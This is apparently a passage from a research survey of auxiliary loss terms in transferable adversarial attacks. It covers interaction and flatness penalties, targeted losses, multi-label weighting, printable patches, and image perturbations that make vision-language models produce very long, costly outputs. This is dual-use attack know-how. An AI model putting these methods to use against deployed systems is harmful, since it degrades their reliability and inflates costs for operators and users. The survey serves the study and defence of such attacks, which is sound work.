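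With more than two parts, the interaction of a pair also depends on which other parts are present, so the definition averages over all the possibilities. Computing this for every pair would be hopeless, but the average over all pairs has a much simpler form:

$$\mathbb{E}_{i,j}[I_{ij}] = \frac{1}{n-1}\,\mathbb{E}_i\big[v(\Omega) - v(\Omega\setminus\{i\}) - v(\{i\}) + v(\emptyset)\big]$$

Ω is the set of all n parts, and computing the average on the right requires evaluating only each part alone and the full perturbation without that part. The attack maximises the classification loss minus λ times this average. To save computation, it divides the image into a 16 × 16 grid and treats each of the 256 cells as one part. At every step, it draws 32 random groups of 32 cells and estimates the average from them. Each group requires two extra passes through the network, one with the perturbation only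 in that group and one with it only in the other cells, so a step takes roughly 65 times as much computation as a PGD step.

#### What the proofs cover

Wang, Ren and colleagues proved that several plain gradient steps produce larger average interactions than a single step of the same total size, and that a modified form of momentum and averaging the gradient over random noise both reduce interactions. The proofs use approximations that ignore higher-order terms. They also omit the sign function and clipping, and they cover only the surrogate model.

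The link between interactions and transfer in that paper is an observed correlation. The experiment used two ResNets and two DenseNets, varied how strongly the attack penalised perturbation size, and stopped every run at the same L2 norm. Among perturbations made on one family of networks, those with larger interactions had less effect on the other family. This fits the hypothesis, but the correlation could also come from something else that the attack settings change.

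The abstract of the 2020 paper claims a proof of the negative correlation, though the main text calls it partial. In *Proving Common Mechanisms Shared by Twelve Methods of Boosting Adversarial Transferability* (2022), Zhang, Wang and colleagues, who include much of the same team, acknowledge that the earlier version did not prove the correlation and offer a new argument. They assume that networks use similar concepts for the same class but often differ in which class they rank second. If the surrogate's runner-up for a cat is "dog", the attack pushes the image towards "dog", which helps little against a model whose runner-up is "horse". If the surrogate gives several wrong classes similar scores, the attack mainly suppresses "cat", which should work on both models. Under further assumptions about the network, Zhang and colleagues prove that balanced scores go with smaller interactions. They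 give only an intuitive argument that balanced scores improve transfer, and they concede that transfer is mathematically ill-defined without assumptions about how the two models differ.

#### The original results

The experiments used a perturbation budget of 16/255 and 100 steps of size 2/255. They set λ to 1 for ResNet surrogates and 2 for the others. The table shows the average of the published success rates on seven unseen models, with ResNet-34 as the surrogate.

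| Attack | Average success |
|---|---|
| PGD | 43.7% |
| Momentum | 55.5% |
| PGD with the interaction penalty | 68.8% |
| Gradients averaged over random noise | 70.2% |
| SGM | 74.1% |
| SGM with the interaction penalty | 78.6% |
| All of these methods together | 84.0% |

SGM takes more of the gradient from skip connections, the shortcuts that carry a layer's input past it. The penalty added 25 points to PGD but only 4 to SGM, or 8 to SGM with DenseNet-121 as the surrogate. Averaging gradients over noise, with no extra loss term, did slightly better than the penalty.

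In the ablation, transfer success kept rising as λ increased from zero, the PGD baseline. Even without the classification loss, optimising the interaction term produced perturbations that transferred better than random noise of the same size, which suggests that the term contributes to the attack on its own. However, the term can reduce success on models close to the surrogate. For perturbations made on an ensemble that included ResNet-152, success on that network fell from 99.9% to 94.1%.

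Momentum attacks often transfer best before the last step, so Wang, Ren and colleagues reported each attack at its best step to make the comparison fair. They chose that step for each image using the results on the other images. This choice relies on the unseen model's outputs, so the published rates are somewhat higher than an attack without access to those outputs would typically achieve.

### Flat regions of the loss

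Another group of terms depends on the shape of the loss around the adversarial example. Suppose the surrogate's loss is 5 − 100d² near one peak and 4 − d² near another, where d is the distance from the top. An unseen model might have the same peaks shifted by 0.2. Its loss would then be 1 at the top of the surrogate's first peak and 3.96 at the top of the second, so the lower but flatter peak transfers better.

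The gradient norm penalty (GNP), from Wu, Luo and Wunsch (2023), in *GNP Attack*, looks for flat regions by penalising the length of the input gradient:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\; J(x+\delta, y) - \lambda\,\|\nabla_x J(x+\delta, y)\|_2$$

With g for the input gradient and u for g divided by its length, the gradient of this objective is g − λHu, where H is again the matrix of second derivatives. Like Miyato and colleagues, GNP approximates Hu with the difference between two gradients. It takes the second one, g₊, a distance r further along u:

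$$Hu \approx \frac{g_+ - g}{r}, \qquad g - \lambda Hu \approx (1+\beta)\,g - \beta\,g_+, \qquad \beta = \frac{\lambda}{r}$$

The usual settings are β = 0.8 and r = 0.01. If one coordinate of the gradient is 0.4 now and 0.6 a little further on, the combined value is 1.8 × 0.4 − 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.24. The loss is getting steeper in that coordinate, so the penalty reduces its influence. If the second value were 0.2, the result would be 0.56, because the slope is levelling off. A sign step uses only the sign of the combined value. If a coordinate's gradient keeps its sign, the step changes only when the gradient grows by a factor of more than 2.25 over the distance r. That distance is tiny, about 0.007 of a brightness level per value when spread over a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels.

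Wu and colleagues made perturbations on ResNet-50 for 5,000 ImageNet images. At a budget of 8/255, GNP raised the average success on ten unseen models from 27.5% to 54.0% for I-FGSM and from 38.5% to 52.2% for MI-FGSM. At 16/255, it raised MI-FGSM's average from 62.8% to 79.0%. On six defended models, GNP added about 13 points to a base attack that already used random resizing and shifting. With I-FGSM as the base, the gain over β = 0 was fairly steady for β between 0.6 and 1.6. Every attack ran for 100 steps, but GNP computes two gradients per step.

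Flatness and interactions are closely related. Zhang and colleagues show that the sum of the interactions is approximately δᵀHδ, the curvature of the loss along the perturbation. GNP's correction, λHu, depends on the curvature along the gradient. The two penalties may therefore restrict similar properties of the loss, but in different directions.

### The penalty and the averaging in PGN

The gradient is zero at the top of any smooth peak, sharp or flat, so its length at that one point cannot tell them apart. Within a distance of 0.2 it reaches 40 on the sharp peak in the example above and only 0.4 on the flat one. Ge and colleagues therefore start from a penalty on the largest gradient anywhere near the adversarial example:

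$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\; J(x+\delta,y) - \lambda \max_{\|x'-(x+\delta)\|\le\zeta}\|\nabla_{x'} J(x',y)\|_2$$

Finding the largest gradient would take too long, so their attack, PGN (short for "penalizing gradient norm"), uses a random nearby point x′ instead. It also evaluates the classification loss at x′ rather than at the adversarial example itself. Each step then proceeds as follows:

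1. Draw a random point x′ near the current image and compute its gradient, g.
2. Move a short distance s from x′ against that gradient and compute a second gradient, g₋.
3. Combine the two as (1 − b)g + b g₋, with b = λ/s.
4. Repeat for 20 random points, average the results and take a momentum step.

The third step uses the same finite-difference approximation as GNP, except that the second point is behind the first instead of ahead of it. When b has its usual value of 0.5, this step averages the two gradients.

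At b = 1, PGN would use only the gradient at the lower point. This resembles one step of RAP, an attack without an auxiliary term. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability with Low-Cost Optimization via Maximin Expected Flatness* (2024) writes RAP as a max-min problem, in which the attack searches for the lowest loss near the adversarial example and changes the example to raise that loss. A sharp peak scores poorly on this objective because the loss drops quickly around it.

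PGN thus combines a gradient penalty with averaging over random points that differ from the current image by up to 48/255 per pixel value, three times the budget. Averaging alone reduces the influence of details in the surrogate's gradient that are specific to one point, so it could improve transfer even if flatness had no effect.

The original experiments partly separate the two effects. The following results are for perturbations made on Inception-v3, one of several surrogates in the paper. With one random point per step, the penalty added 5.3 points to I-FGSM and 7.2 to MI-FGSM on average. Another test, on I-FGSM and four unseen networks, compared the approximation with exact second derivatives:

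| Version | Average success | Time for 1,000 images | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 30.1% | 52 s | 1,631 MiB |
| With the penalty, exact | 40.5% | 470 s | 7,887 MiB |
| With the penalty, approximated | 39.2% | 96 s | 1,631 MiB |

The approximation retains nearly all of the penalty's gain at about a fifth of the running time, but that gain is only about 10 percentage points. On six unseen models, three of them adversarially trained, the average success rate was 33.6% for MI-FGSM and 72.8% for the full PGN attack. Most of this 39-point difference probably comes from PGN's 20 random points rather than the penalty.

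The penalty seems to help even with averaging in place. When Ge and colleagues varied b while keeping the wide neighbourhood, success peaked at b = 0.5. However, the size of the second step is somewhat unclear, because the derivation divides the gradient by its L2 norm while the printed algorithm divides it by its L1 norm. With the L1 norm, the changes to a 299 × 299 image would total only 1.6/255, so g and g₋ would be practically identical and b would have no effect. Since b did affect the results, the code presumably takes a larger step.

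### The 2026 benchmark

The papers above use different surrogates, step counts and test models, but the benchmark by Wang and colleagues (February 2026) tests the attacks under common settings. It uses 1,000 images, ResNet-50 as the surrogate, a budget of 16/255 and ten steps of 1.6/255. The thirteen test models are four convolutional networks (including the surrogate), four transformers and five defences. Attacks with a special objective use MI-FGSM as their base unless they have their own update procedure.

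Average attack success rates are 38.3% for MI-FGSM, 43.6% for GNP, 70.6% for PGN and 91.2% for OPS. These averages include the surrogate, on which nearly every attack succeeds. Without it, they are 33.1%, 38.9%, 68.2% and 90.4%, respectively. OPS has no auxiliary term. It varies the surrogate by applying random transformations and also adds random perturbations to the input.

The benchmark counts every wrong answer as a success, including errors that the model would make on the clean image, so the averages would be above zero even without an attack. On the adversarially trained model, I-FGSM, MI-FGSM and one-step FGSM all score about 40%, and much of that is probably the model's ordinary error rate.

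The next table separates the three unseen convolutional networks (VGG-16, MobileNet-v2 and Inception-v3) from two of the transformers (ViT and PiT).

| Attack | Change to the objective | Convolutional networks | ViT and PiT |
|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | None | 29.3% | 9.6% |
| MI-FGSM | None | 49.6% | 18.5% |
| TAP | Adds feature and smoothness rewards | 84.0% | 20.3% |
| ATA | Adds an attention reward | 30.0% | 9.8% |
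| Interaction-reduced attack | Adds an interaction penalty | 49.7% | 18.9% |
| GNP | Adds a gradient penalty | 59.5% | 22.9% |
| PGN | Adds a gradient penalty, with averaging | 86.8% | 59.4% |
| ILA | Replaces the loss | 55.6% | 18.2% |
| FIA | Replaces the loss | 59.1% | 16.3% |
| BFA | Replaces the loss | 90.4% | 63.0% |
| OPS | None | 98.7% | 93.0% |

TAP gains 34 points over MI-FGSM on the convolutional networks but hardly any on the transformers. Other convolutional networks apparently rely on the features TAP disturbs in ResNet-50, while ViT and PiT rely on them much less. An average over only architectures similar to ResNet-50 would have made TAP look almost as good as PGN.

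ATA stays within about two points of I-FGSM on all thirteen models, probably because its run used no momentum and the attention term had almost no effect at the chosen weight. This is weak evidence against attention terms in general, since the benchmark does not test other weights.

BFA shows that perturbations optimized with a feature-based objective can transfer well to transformers, but it replaces the cross-entropy loss, so its result is weak evidence about the effect of adding a feature term to that loss. ILA and FIA also replace the loss and do much worse. How an attack selects and weights features seems to matter more than whether it uses them.

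Among the flatness attacks, the difference between GNP and PGN suggests that averaging gradients accounts for most of the improvement in transfer. GRA, which averages gradients over nearby points but has no gradient norm penalty, reaches 67.9%, 2.7 points below PGN. The comparison is inexact because GRA also penalises gradients whose signs fluctuate between steps. VMI-FGSM, an older method that also samples nearby points, reaches 52.7%, well above GNP. The best attack in the benchmark's gradient-based class is MEF, which seeks flat regions with a max-min objective and reaches 77.5%.

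#### The missing gain from the interaction penalty

The interaction-reduced attack is within 1.5 points of MI-FGSM on all thirteen models and averages 38.4% overall. (The benchmark lists 36.9%, which does not match the thirteen individual figures.) In the original paper, the penalty improved PGD by 25 points with ResNet-34 as the surrogate. Several differences in the settings could explain the gap.

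The first is the base attack. The original comparison was with PGD, while MI-FGSM already includes momentum. With ResNet-34, momentum alone gained 12 points over PGD, about half as much as the penalty. The penalty still led momentum by 13 points, a lead the benchmark does not reproduce.

The number of steps is another plausible cause. In the benchmark, ten steps of 1.6/255 add up to exactly the budget, so a pixel that moves the wrong way even once can no longer reach the limit. The original attack could move each pixel by a total of 200/255, more than twelve times the budget, so it had plenty of room to rearrange the perturbation. The theory also predicts that interactions build up over many steps, so a ten-step attack may have less interaction to remove.

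The weight may differ too. The original implementation drops the factor 1/(n − 1) from the average interaction, which is 1/255 with 256 cells. Code that kept this factor and still used λ = 1 would make the penalty 255 times weaker, and the penalty might then hardly change the sign steps. No published run varies only one of these settings, so the cause is unconfirmed. Repeating the benchmark with 100 steps and several weights would help identify it.

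GNP's gain was also smaller in the benchmark. With the same surrogate, budget and target (VGG-16), it improved MI-FGSM by 16.6 points with 100 steps in the original paper and by 11.0 points with ten steps in the benchmark. In both runs, the step size times the number of steps equalled the budget, so a difference in total step length cannot explain the gap.

#### Computation and choice of surrogate

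The benchmark runs most attacks for ten steps, but the computation per step varies. MI-FGSM needs one gradient per step, GNP two and PGN forty at its usual settings. OPS also combines gradients from many altered inputs. A large lead at equal steps therefore does not show that an attack is more effective per gradient. The original interaction experiments have the same problem, since every step of the penalised attack required dozens of extra passes.

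The benchmark also leaves out combinations of attacks from different categories, so it doesn't show whether a penalty would improve OPS. Earlier results suggest that the benefit shrinks as the base attack gets stronger. Ge and colleagues found that PGN raised the average success rate of an attack with random resizing and padding from 54.6% to 84.1%, but raised that of a stronger attack, which randomly alters the image's frequencies, only from 71.4% to 78.0%. Success rates are generally much lower in the benchmark's targeted tests, where the unseen model has to give a chosen wrong answer.

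Shaar and colleagues reran BFA from ResNet-50 and obtained similar results to the benchmark, for example 49.5% on ViT compared with 52.7%. Their own attack, LTA, tries to avoid surrogate-specific noise by changing the compressed code from which an image generator rebuilds the picture. It uses an auxiliary term for a different purpose, to keep the rebuilt image near the pixel budget:

$$R = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \max\big(|\delta_i| - \varepsilon,\; 0\big)$$

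LTA's penalty term has a weight of 10 and is zero when the perturbation is within the 16/255 budget. A penalty suits LTA because clipping the pixels and encoding the image again would change the code. With ResNet-50 as the source model, LTA fooled four transformers 86.5% of the time on average, compared with 72.8% for BFA. But a penalty does not guarantee that every pixel change stays within the budget, so LTA may have had slightly more freedom than attacks with a hard cap. It also used 150 steps, with four random transformations per step.

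The choice of surrogate can change how attacks rank. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, BFA had an average success rate of 82.7% over nine models, including the surrogate, while ILPD, which mixes features of the clean image into those of the altered one, averaged 74.4%. With VGG-16, ILPD was slightly ahead, at 79.3% to BFA's 78.9%.

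## Terms that steer the model towards a chosen output

In the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, BFA's success rate on three unseen convolutional networks dropped from 90.4% to 3.8% when the attack had to make them output a chosen wrong label.

*Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2024) points out that an untargeted attack is in effect a targeted attack on whichever wrong label is easiest to reach. An untargeted attack can also succeed on another model even if the perturbation has much less effect there. Suppose that on both the surrogate and an unseen model, the logits are 5 for the true class, 3 for a similar class and 0 for the target. On the surrogate, a perturbation lowers the true class by 4 and raises the target by 4, which gives (1, 3, 4), so the surrogate predicts the target. If the unseen model's logits change only 60% as much, they become (2.6, 3, 2.4), and the model predicts the similar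 class, which is wrong but is not the target.

The success of a targeted attack depends heavily on which class is chosen as the target. In *On Success and Simplicity*, Zhao, Liu and Larson (2020) varied where the target ranked among the model's classes for the original image. With targeted cross-entropy, the success rate on unseen models was 89.9% when the target ranked second and 25.1% when it ranked last of 1,000.

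### The shrinking gradient of targeted cross-entropy

A targeted attack usually minimises the cross-entropy for the target label t. Written with logits, the loss and its slope with respect to the target's logit are

$$J = -\log p_t = -z_t + \log\sum_j e^{z_j}, \qquad \frac{\partial J}{\partial z_t} = p_t - 1$$

The slope is close to −1 at the start and approaches zero as the attack succeeds:

| Logits (true, other, target) | Target's probability | Slope |
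|---|---|---|
| (4, 1, 0) | 0.017 | −0.983 |
| (4, 1, 4) | 0.488 | −0.512 |
| (2, 1, 8) | 0.9966 | −0.0034 |
| (2, 1, 12) | 0.99994 | −0.00006 |

A small gradient does not shorten a sign step, but Li, Deng and colleagues (2020) argue in *Towards Transferable Targeted Attack* that it does harm through momentum. If the attack adds up raw gradients, the large early ones outweigh the small late ones. MI-FGSM's scaling prevents this, but it gives a nearly uninformative gradient as much influence as a strong one. They found that the last few updates of a 20-step attack were almost identical, which they called "noise curing".

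### Po+Trip

Li and colleagues replace cross-entropy with a distance that gets steeper near the target, and add a term that pushes the image away from its true class. The distance comes from the Poincaré ball, a model of hyperbolic geometry in which distances grow without limit towards the edge:

$$d(u,v) = \mathrm{arccosh}\left(1 + \frac{2\|u-v\|_2^2}{(1-\|u\|_2^2)(1-\|v\|_2^2)}\right)$$

Here u is the vector of logits divided by the sum of their absolute values. The target v has an entry of 0.9999 for the chosen class and 0 for the others, because an entry of exactly 1 would put v infinitely far away. Along a straight line from the centre towards v, the slope of the distance has magnitude 2/(1 − r²), where r is how far u is from the centre. It grows from 2.7 at r = 0.5 to 10.5 at 0.9 and about 100 at 0.99, whereas the slope of cross-entropy shrinks as the target's probability rises.

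The added term is a triplet loss, which compares the distance to a wanted label with the distance to an unwanted one. Its distance is based on the angle between the logit vector and a label. Since each label vector has a single non-zero entry, the formula simplifies to

$$R = \max\left(0,\; \frac{|z_y| - |z_t|}{\|z\|_2} + \gamma\right)$$

where y is the true class and γ is 0.007. For logits of 6 for the true class, 2 for another and 3 for the target, the vector has length 7 and R is 3/7 + 0.007, or about 0.44. If the true class and the target swap values, R is zero. The term therefore stops acting almost as soon as the target overtakes the true class on the surrogate. The absolute values are also odd, because a true-class logit of −6 counts as much as one of +6.

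The attack minimises d + λR, where d is the Poincaré distance, R is the triplet term and λ = 0.01. Li and colleagues crafted perturbations on five networks at a time and tested them on a sixth, using 20 steps and a budget of 16 levels. With random resizing and padding, the average success rate on the unseen network was 29.1% for cross-entropy, 35.9% for the Poincaré distance alone and 38.0% with the triplet term added. With gradient smoothing instead, the rates were 30.6%, 38.3% and 39.4%. The triplet term accounts for one or two of the roughly nine percentage points gained over cross-entropy.

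The Poincaré distance's contribution is less certain. The printed algorithm also omits MI-FGSM's scaling of each gradient, so the change to the update rule may have contributed. The attack with cross-entropy reached the target on only 81.2% of images, even on the five networks used to craft the perturbations, which suggests that 20 steps were too few.

### A plain logit loss and more steps

Zhao and colleagues tested that possibility. They also tried a much simpler attack loss, −z_t, which has no auxiliary term and keeps a slope of −1 however confident the model becomes. All attacks used momentum, gradient smoothing and random resizing with padding, with steps of two brightness levels and the same budget of 16. The table gives success rates after 20, 100 and 300 steps. The last row shows results from the kind of test that Li and colleagues used, with up to 100 steps.

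| Surrogate and unseen model | Cross-entropy | Po+Trip | Logit loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121 | 26.9 / 39.4 / 42.6% | 26.7 / 53.0 / 54.7% | 29.3 / 63.3 / 72.5% |
| ResNet-50 to VGG-16 | 17.3 / 27.3 / 30.4% | 18.8 / 34.2 / 34.4% | 24.0 / 55.7 / 62.7% |
| DenseNet-121 to ResNet-50 | 13.1 / 17.3 / 19.4% | 10.1 / 14.7 / 14.7% | 17.2 / 39.7 / 43.7% |
| Five similar networks to a sixth | 51.6 / 87.7% | 56.8 / 84.4% | 57.8 / 88.1% |

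In the last row, Po+Trip leads cross-entropy by five points after 20 steps but trails it by three after 100. The original result therefore compared unfinished attacks. However, with ResNet-50 as the surrogate, Po+Trip still beats cross-entropy after 300 steps, though it loses with DenseNet-121. Zhao and colleagues did not test the Poincaré distance without the triplet term, so their results do not show which of the two fails. They suspect that the growing gradients make the attack overshoot.

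The logit loss did better than Po+Trip and cross-entropy in nearly every test. For the lowest-ranked targets, it succeeded 52.8% of the time, compared with 38.2% for Po+Trip and 25.1% for cross-entropy. But cross-entropy was best for second-ranked targets, so testing only easy targets would have made it look like the best loss overall. *Logit Margin Matters* (2023) repeated the transfer test from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121 with the logit loss and got 71.8% success after 300 steps, close to the original 72.5%.

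Zhao and colleagues attribute the improvement to the constant slope, but that is probably only part of the explanation. Their appendix also tests the Carlini–Wagner loss, which raises the target's logit relative to its strongest rival. Without its cutoff κ, this loss also has a constant slope, yet its adversarial examples transferred much worse. Like cross-entropy, it uses part of each step to lower the logits of rival classes, and the strongest rivals on the surrogate may not be the strongest on another model. Zhao and colleagues suggest that suppressing other classes interferes with raising the target's logit.

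They also compared these simple losses with FDA, an attack that trains a small classifier for each target class on the surrogate's internal features. FDA's loss includes a reward for moving those features away from the original image's, and the version they tested adds cross-entropy. The test had no budget and started from random noise. In transfers from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121, FDA succeeded 65.8% of the time, cross-entropy alone 69.3%, the logit loss 84.1% and Po+Trip 88.1%, one of the few cases where Po+Trip came first. On VGG-16, the logit loss succeeded 74.2% of the time and Po+Trip 67.8%.

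### Self-universality

A universal perturbation pushes almost any image towards the same label. Wei, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancing the Self-Universality for Transferable Targeted Attacks*, noticed that the targeted attacks that transfer better also produce perturbations that work on more images. Optimising over many images would require extra data, so they use different parts of one image instead. Their self-universality attack (SU) minimises

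$$J(x+\delta,t) + J(\hat x+\delta,t) - \lambda\cos\big(f_l(x+\delta),\, f_l(\hat x+\delta)\big)$$

where x̂ is a random crop covering a tenth of the image, enlarged to full size. The attack adds the same perturbation to both versions. The last term rewards a small angle between their features in layer l, and λ is 0.001.

This favours a dominant perturbation because the easiest way to give two different pictures similar features is to add a strong feature to both. For example, if the features are (3, 1) for the whole image and (1, 3) for the crop, their cosine similarity is 0.6. If the perturbation adds (4, 0) to both, they become (7, 1) and (5, 3), and the similarity rises to 0.92. The cross-entropy losses make the shared feature one of the target class.

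In the ablation, average success on unseen models across four surrogates was 9.8% with cross-entropy alone, 10.9% with the crop added, and 15.6% with both the crop and the similarity term. Most of the gain therefore comes from the similarity term. The main results imply an average of 17.4% for the full attack, so the ablation may have used slightly different settings.

As with Po+Trip, the number of steps decides the result. These are the success rates from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121:

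| Attack | 20 steps | 100 steps | 300 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 27.1% | 39.7% | 44.3% |
| Cross-entropy with SU | 6.2% | 27.8% | 54.2% |
| Logit loss | 30.4% | 64.4% | 71.8% |
| Logit loss with SU | 23.8% | 63.9% | 75.5% |

SU looks harmful after 20 steps. Its later gain with cross-entropy is probably related to the shrinking gradient. Once the target's probability passes 0.999, the slope of cross-entropy is smaller than λ, so even this lightly weighted term can change the step. Wei and colleagues report that SU kept the gradient from vanishing. The logit loss's gradient doesn't shrink this way, and over all twelve pairs of models SU raises the average only from 22.6% to 25.6%. Wei and colleagues add that the similarity term has less influence here because the cosine can't exceed 1, while the logit loss can improve without limit.

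Replacing cross-entropy with the logit loss helped more than adding self-universality (SU) to cross-entropy. *Enhancing Transferability of Targeted Adversarial Examples* (2024) uses stronger random image transformations, rather than a similarity term, to pursue SU.

### Targeted results in the 2026 benchmark

Wang and colleagues ran their targeted tests with the same surrogate, budget and thirteen models as their untargeted tests, but for 300 steps instead of ten. The last column excludes the surrogate.

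| Attack | Main change | All thirteen | Without the surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| SU | Adds a crop and a similarity term | 10.8% | 3.4% |
| Po+Trip | Replaces the loss and adds a triplet term | 11.6% | 4.3% |
| FFT | Fine-tunes the example in feature space | 13.3% | 6.3% |
| Logit loss | Replaces the loss | 14.8% | 11.2% |
| CFM | Mixes in features of clean images | 37.7% | 32.4% |
| Everywhere | Attacks many small regions of the image | 41.3% | 36.4% |
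| L2T | Transforms the input | 56.6% | 53.0% |

SU and Po+Trip both succeed on every image on the surrogate, which accounts for most of their averages. None of the three best attacks depends on an auxiliary term. L2T was not even designed for targeted attacks. Against adversarial training and three other defences, no attack in the table exceeded 3%. (OPS, with a listed average of 37.7%, appears to be an exception, but its 45.2% on the adversarially trained model is so far out of line that the figure may count any error.)

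Wang and colleagues claim that attacks on intermediate features consistently beat attacks on the logits, but in their own results the logit loss did better than FFT. They also count Po+Trip as a feature attack, although both parts of its loss use logits.

In the benchmark, SU succeeded 6.2% of the time from ResNet-50 to VGG-16, compared with 45.4% in the original paper using cross-entropy. The step count and budget were the same, but the base attack may not have been. Wei and colleagues combined SU with momentum, gradient smoothing and random resizing, whereas the benchmark's default base is MI-FGSM. Zhao and colleagues found that resizing provides most of the targeted transfer and that momentum alone makes little difference. If the benchmark ran SU without resizing, that could explain much of the drop. The logit loss also did worse on VGG-16 than in its original paper but better on Inception-v3,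 so other settings probably differ too.

### Several labels at once

A multi-label classifier gives each label its own probability and outputs every label whose probability is above a threshold, usually 0.5. An attack may have to suppress several labels together or make a chosen set of labels rank highest. Each requirement becomes a term in the objective, and there may be no single perturbation that meets them all.

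*Multi-label Adversarial Attack with New Measures and Self-paced Constraint Weighting* (Su, Wu and Zhu) shows a photograph labelled "person", "motorbike" and "boat". The attack has to push the probabilities of all three labels below 0.5.

| Weight on "person" | Person | Motorbike | Boat | Labels removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.38 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.87 | 0.39 | 0.37 | 2 |

With equal weights, the attack concentrates on "person" but fails to remove it, and narrowly fails to remove "motorbike" too. If the penalty is the sum of the excesses over 0.5, this result has a penalty of 0.12 + 0.05 = 0.17. The second result, which removes only "motorbike", has a higher penalty of 0.37, even though it removes more labels. With a weight of 0.1 on "person", the penalties become 0.062 and 0.037, so the attack is steered towards the second result. However, that result leaves the model more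 confident that the picture contains a person.

Su and colleagues set such weights automatically. If h_j is the amount by which requirement j fell short at the previous step, and s is a threshold that starts at 0.01, the weight is

$$w_j = \frac{s}{\max(h_j,\, s)}$$

The objective squares each shortfall, so an unweighted requirement pulls on the perturbation in proportion to its shortfall. "Person" would pull with a strength of 0.12 and "motorbike" with 0.05. The weights of 0.083 and 0.2 reduce both pulls to 0.01, so a label that has little chance of reaching its goal no longer dominates the step just because it is far away. The threshold rises by 1% whenever the objective improves and falls back when it does not. Each rise restores some of the weight of the harder requirements.

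They also prove that if different groups of requirements can hold only in separate regions of the input space, an attack with equal weights keeps moving between those regions. In an experiment on 400 images, the attack failed more often as the weight on the five hardest requirements increased. When the task was to remove all true labels from the ten highest-ranked labels, the full method succeeded on 91.4% of images from the VOC 2012 dataset, against 89.3% for the best competitor. The method also changes how the attack measures failure, so the 2.1-point gain is not due to weighting alone.

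### Longer answers from vision-language models

An attack can also target a property of the output, such as its length, rather than a specific output. A vision-language model generates text about an image one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, until it produces an end-of-sequence token or reaches a limit. Longer answers take more time and energy. In *Inducing High Energy-Latency of Large Vision-Language Models with Verbose Images*, Gao, Bai and colleagues (2024) look for small image changes that lengthen the answer, to test the model's worst-case time and energy use.

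Length is a whole number with no useful gradient, so they minimise a weighted sum of three substitutes:

- The average probability of the end-of-sequence token. If that probability were a constant 0.05 at every position, the expected length would be 20 tokens. At 0.005 it would be 200.
- The distance between the model's probabilities for each token and a uniform distribution. A low value means that the model is uncertain about what comes next.
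- The negative of the nuclear norm of the hidden states, the internal vectors for the generated tokens. This norm is about 1.41 for two identical vectors of length 1 and 2 for two at right angles, so the term rewards variety.

The weights first scale the three terms to the same size and then divide each by a function of the step number, T(t) = a ln t + b. For the end-of-sequence term, T is about 3 at step 10 and 49 at step 1,000, so its relative influence falls sharply. A running average smooths the changes. But the printed constants can't all be right. T is zero for the uncertainty term, which would make its weight infinite, and negative for the end-of-sequence term during the first seven steps, when the attack would encourage the model to stop early. Giving the terms equal loss values also doesn't guarantee that their gradients are equal in size.

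With a budget of 8 levels, 1,000 steps and a limit of 512 tokens, the attack made captions 7.87 times as long on average for images from MS-COCO, a set of everyday photographs. That average hides a wide range. The caption length rose from 10 to 319 tokens for the model BLIP, but only from 64 to 140 for InstructBLIP. The ablation used BLIP-2, whose captions normally have about nine tokens:

| Terms | Tokens, MS-COCO | Tokens, ImageNet |
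|---|---|---|
| End-of-sequence | 119 | 148 |
| Uncertainty | 140 | 161 |
| Diversity | 104 | 129 |
| End-of-sequence and uncertainty | 178 | 218 |
| End-of-sequence and diversity | 151 | 152 |
| Uncertainty and diversity | 177 | 206 |
| All three | 227 | 251 |
| All three, without decay or smoothing of the weights | 152 | 145 |

Every term lengthens the captions, but the end-of-sequence term, which is the most direct, does not have the largest effect. The uncertainty term probably also suppresses the end-of-sequence token, because a uniform distribution over tens of thousands of tokens leaves it with almost no probability. The weighting of the terms matters too. On ImageNet, three terms without the schedule produced shorter captions than the end-of-sequence term alone (last row). The longer captions were also less accurate. For BLIP-2 on MS-COCO, the share of mentioned objects that were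 not in the picture rose from 12% to 52%.

*Energy-Latency Manipulation of Multi-modal Large Language Models via Verbose Samples* (2024) extends the method to video, with a term that rewards variety among the frames' features. *An Image Is Worth Ten Thousand Words* (2025) argues that the end-of-sequence probability is only a proxy for output length, and makes the number of tokens an explicit goal. According to the survey *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (2026), this attack changes the prompt as well as the image and produces more than 10,000 tokens from a single query.

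Fu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) reverse the diversity term in *LingoLoop Attack*. They found that very long outputs tend to be loops, and that looping goes with small, uniform hidden states. Their attack therefore penalises large hidden-state vectors, whereas the nuclear norm rewards larger vectors as well as more varied ones. It also gives the end-of-sequence term more weight where an ending is likely, for example after punctuation. On Qwen2.5-VL-3B, attacked images regularly pushed the output to the length limit, and with the limit relaxed they produced up to 367 times as many tokens as the clean image. Long answers evidently do not require variety, since opposite terms can both produce them.

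Gao and colleagues' attack still works on newer models, but with a smaller effect. *Hidden Tail* (2025) measured average outputs of 475 tokens on Qwen2.5-VL, 1,224 on MiMo-VL and 1,079 on Gemma3, roughly four to six times the clean lengths. The answers contained so much repetition and irrelevant text that their quality dropped noticeably. *Hidden Tail*'s own attack, which is also designed to keep the visible answer good, reached between 1,495 and 1,831 tokens.

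*ChronoPatch* (2026) uses only the attacked model's final responses, not its gradients, but it outperformed Verbose Images in seven of eight combinations of model and dataset. The two attacks work under different limits, because ChronoPatch confines its changes to 5% of the image, so the comparison does not isolate the value of the three loss terms.

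## Terms that keep inputs printable, readable or valid

An attack on an image file can give a pixel any value in the valid range, and the model receives exactly that value. Other inputs are more constrained. Printers cannot reproduce every colour, no word lies halfway between two others, and a loan applicant cannot have more open accounts than accounts in total. An auxiliary term can penalise inputs that are far from any that could exist.

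### Printed patches

Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2016), in *Accessorize to a Crime*, attacked face recognition with patterns on printed eyeglass frames. To make the patterns survive printing, they added two terms to the attack loss: a non-printability score (NPS) and total variation. The score compares each colour in the pattern with a palette C of colours that the printer can reproduce. Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019), in *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, write it as

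$$R_{\mathrm{nps}} = \sum_{p} \min_{c\in C} |p - c|$$

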